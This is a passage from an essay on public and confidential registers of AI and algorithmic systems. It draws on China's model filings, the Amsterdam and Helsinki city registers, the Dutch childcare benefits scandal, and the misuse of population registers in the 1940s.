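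*China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, builds partly on that work. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records up to November 2025 to test the common picture of a state-led race towards human-level AI. Private companies dominated both model development and deployment. Most leading developers were making products for shopping, office work or entertainment. Filings surged months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a delay about as long as the official review takes.

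Five provinces accounted for over 80 per cent of the models, but Qian found that local governments pay companies to file, which is a reason to treat that figure with care. One district of Shanghai raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities have similar offers. Officials then cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation. This gives them a reason to raise the count, and some companies may have chosen where to file based on the subsidy.

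The registry also lacks much of the information needed to study progress. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry, because companies rarely file again for a new version. Qian points out that the registry exists to monitor AI's influence on public discourse and social stability, and a regulator with that aim may not care which version a chatbot uses. Still, the research was possible only because the regulator published names, places and dates in a form that anyone could copy. The research informed a foreign debate about competition but gave Chinese users no new way to challenge a chatbot.

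### The argument over Amsterdam and Helsinki

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened two of the first public registers of AI used by cities. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them that year in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* as a way for residents to inspect and comment on their city's systems.

In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied that the registers did offer lessons, but gloomier ones. The registers listed a small number of mostly uncontroversial systems, while software elsewhere in the Dutch state was doing serious damage. A city could use such a list to look responsible, which they called "ethics theater". Registers also treat the city's use of AI as settled, since they explain how each system works but give residents no place to argue that the city shouldn't have it.

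The first criticism was fair in Helsinki's case, because the city's first entries were chatbots and library tools. It was a little less fair to Amsterdam, where one of the first three entries was a model that helped officials decide which reports of illegal holiday letting to investigate. A tenant or landlord could have good reason to worry about such a model.

The second charge has held up better, since the national register's entries still list almost only advantages. But a city with a register can also decide against a system. Amsterdam spent years developing a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation and tried hard to make it fair. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* (2025) reconstructed what happened. A council that represents benefit recipients opposed the model, and a live trial in 2023 showed that it was still biased and no better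 than the caseworkers. The city dropped the model because of the trial and the objections. People could at most have learned from a register entry that there was something to object to. Cities could meet much of Cath and Jansen's criticism by listing systems while they are still proposals, and by listing the systems they rejected and why.

### What an entry would have shown in the benefits scandal

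Cath and Jansen wrote in the aftermath of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) describes the national algorithm register as a response to it. A reasonable test of a register is therefore whether it would have prevented the scandal.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority's benefits office used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefit. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the scores were high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A parent who failed a check could have to repay the entire benefit, because the office read the law as requiring full repayment even when she had failed to document only a small part of her own contribution. Bills ran to tens of thousands of euros. Officials also refused payment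 plans to parents they had labelled as fraudsters, often on weak evidence.

Suppose the office had filed this accurate entry in 2014: "Selects childcare benefit applications for additional checks. An official makes the decision." A parent who found it would have learned that a model existed, but not that it had selected her application. She also would have learned nothing about the repayment rule that was about to ruin her, because the rule wasn't part of the algorithm.

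The entry could have been far more useful if it had listed the model's inputs, because a lawyer or a data protection official would have questioned the use of "nationality". In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. But a fraud office would probably have withheld the inputs from the public, as the British benefits department did with its own model, in which case only a reader with access to the full file could have caught the problem.

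A register leads to oversight only if its readers act on what they learn. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the people in charge had ample information for several years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax agency, wrote in a memo that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and ought to compensate them. Her superiors did nothing with the memo. The national ombudsman publicly criticised the agency the same year. It took a persistent lawyer, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws to force action, and the government resigned in January 2021.

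A later Dutch case moved faster. Journalists collected cases from lawyers who defended students accused of cheating on their grants, and nearly all of the students had a migration background. DutchNews reports that the data protection authority found the grant agency's fraud algorithm "discriminatory in nature without any substantiation", and the government set aside €61 million to repay students. The key evidence was a list of who had been accused. No AI register includes this information, though an agency could publish it as a table without naming anyone.

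### What to file in confidence

The benefits case suggests an argument for filing privately with a regulator. An agency or company can tell a regulator which factors raise a fraud score, what its tests found and how its safeguards work, all of which it would leave out of a public entry. A specialist who reads a hundred such files can notice that the same supplier keeps appearing. Registrants may also be more candid. Since 1976, American pilots have reported near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before anyone at the aviation regulator sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach normally avoids a penalty. The system has received over two million reports, and few pilots would have filed them publicly.

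The argument against confidential filing is that only the regulator sees the file. If the regulator is overworked, timid or on good terms with the industry, nobody else can tell. Palmen's memo was fully confidential. The deletions in Homeland Security's inventory came to light because people outside the government had both versions. OMB, which receives the full version, has not commented publicly on the deletions.

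These arguments mostly concern different pieces of information, so a register can satisfy both. The name, purpose, supplier and responsible office can nearly always be public, along with whether the safeguards are in place. Inputs, thresholds and detailed test results can go to the regulator alone if publishing them would help someone cheat. One OMB rule is worth copying. If an agency waives safeguards for a use it withholds from the public list, it must still publish the number of such uses and the number of safeguards waived for each. A reader could learn that a department has three unlisted tools, one of them with two safeguards waived, and a member of Congress would know what to ask for in a closed session.

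### Lists that helped persecutors

Registers of people have sometimes been deadly, which contradicts the assumption so far that being visible to the state is good for people or, at worst, useless.

In early 1942, as the US Army prepared to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, the Census Bureau gave it counts from the 1940 census, some for single city blocks, and lent it a senior statistician. The army sent about 120,000 people to camps, most of them American citizens. The counts contained no names, so the bureau could say it had kept individual answers confidential. In 2007 the historians Margo Anderson and William Seltzer published evidence that in 1943 the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. This was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality rule for the duration of the war.

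The Netherlands had some of the best population registers in Europe, and they recorded religion. Under German occupation, officials added a separate registration of Jews in 1941 and an identity card that was very hard to forge. City staff in Amsterdam drew a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents. The Germans and their helpers murdered about three quarters of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, compared with about a quarter of those in France. Historians also point to the type of occupation, the cooperation of the Dutch police and the lack of places to hide, so the registers don't explain the whole difference. A resistance group considered the registers important enough to bomb the Amsterdam registry in March 1943, and the Germans shot twelve of the group's members.

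Nobody who designed the Dutch registers in the 1930s meant them for this. They were for pensions, elections and church membership.

Legislators have since tried to stop this from happening again. American law now forbids the Census Bureau to release any individual's answers or let other agencies use them against anyone, and an employee who does so can go to prison for five years. European data protection law bans processing data on religion or ethnic origin, with a list of exceptions, and limits how authorities can reuse data they collected for another purpose.

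These protections have gaps. The American rule covers individuals but not groups, so in 2002 and 2003 the bureau could lawfully give customs officials counts of people of Arab ancestry by city and postcode. For the 2020 census it added random noise to its figures, which obscures the counts for a single block but not for a whole town. Congress can also suspend the rule, as it did in wartime. Old copies of the data survive a change of policy. Dutch municipalities stopped recording the second nationality of Dutch citizens in 2014, but the data protection authority found that in 2018 the tax authority still had it for 1.4 million people.

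An AI register is much less dangerous than a population register because its entries describe software, but the risk returns if they start to describe people. A central log that linked AI agents to their owners would show which clinic each person booked and which lawyer they wrote to. An incident file that names the patients or claimants involved carries the same risk. Investigators need a way to trace the people a faulty tool harmed, but the register only has to hold the tool's identification number, because the hospital or benefits office already knows who those people are and can contact them.
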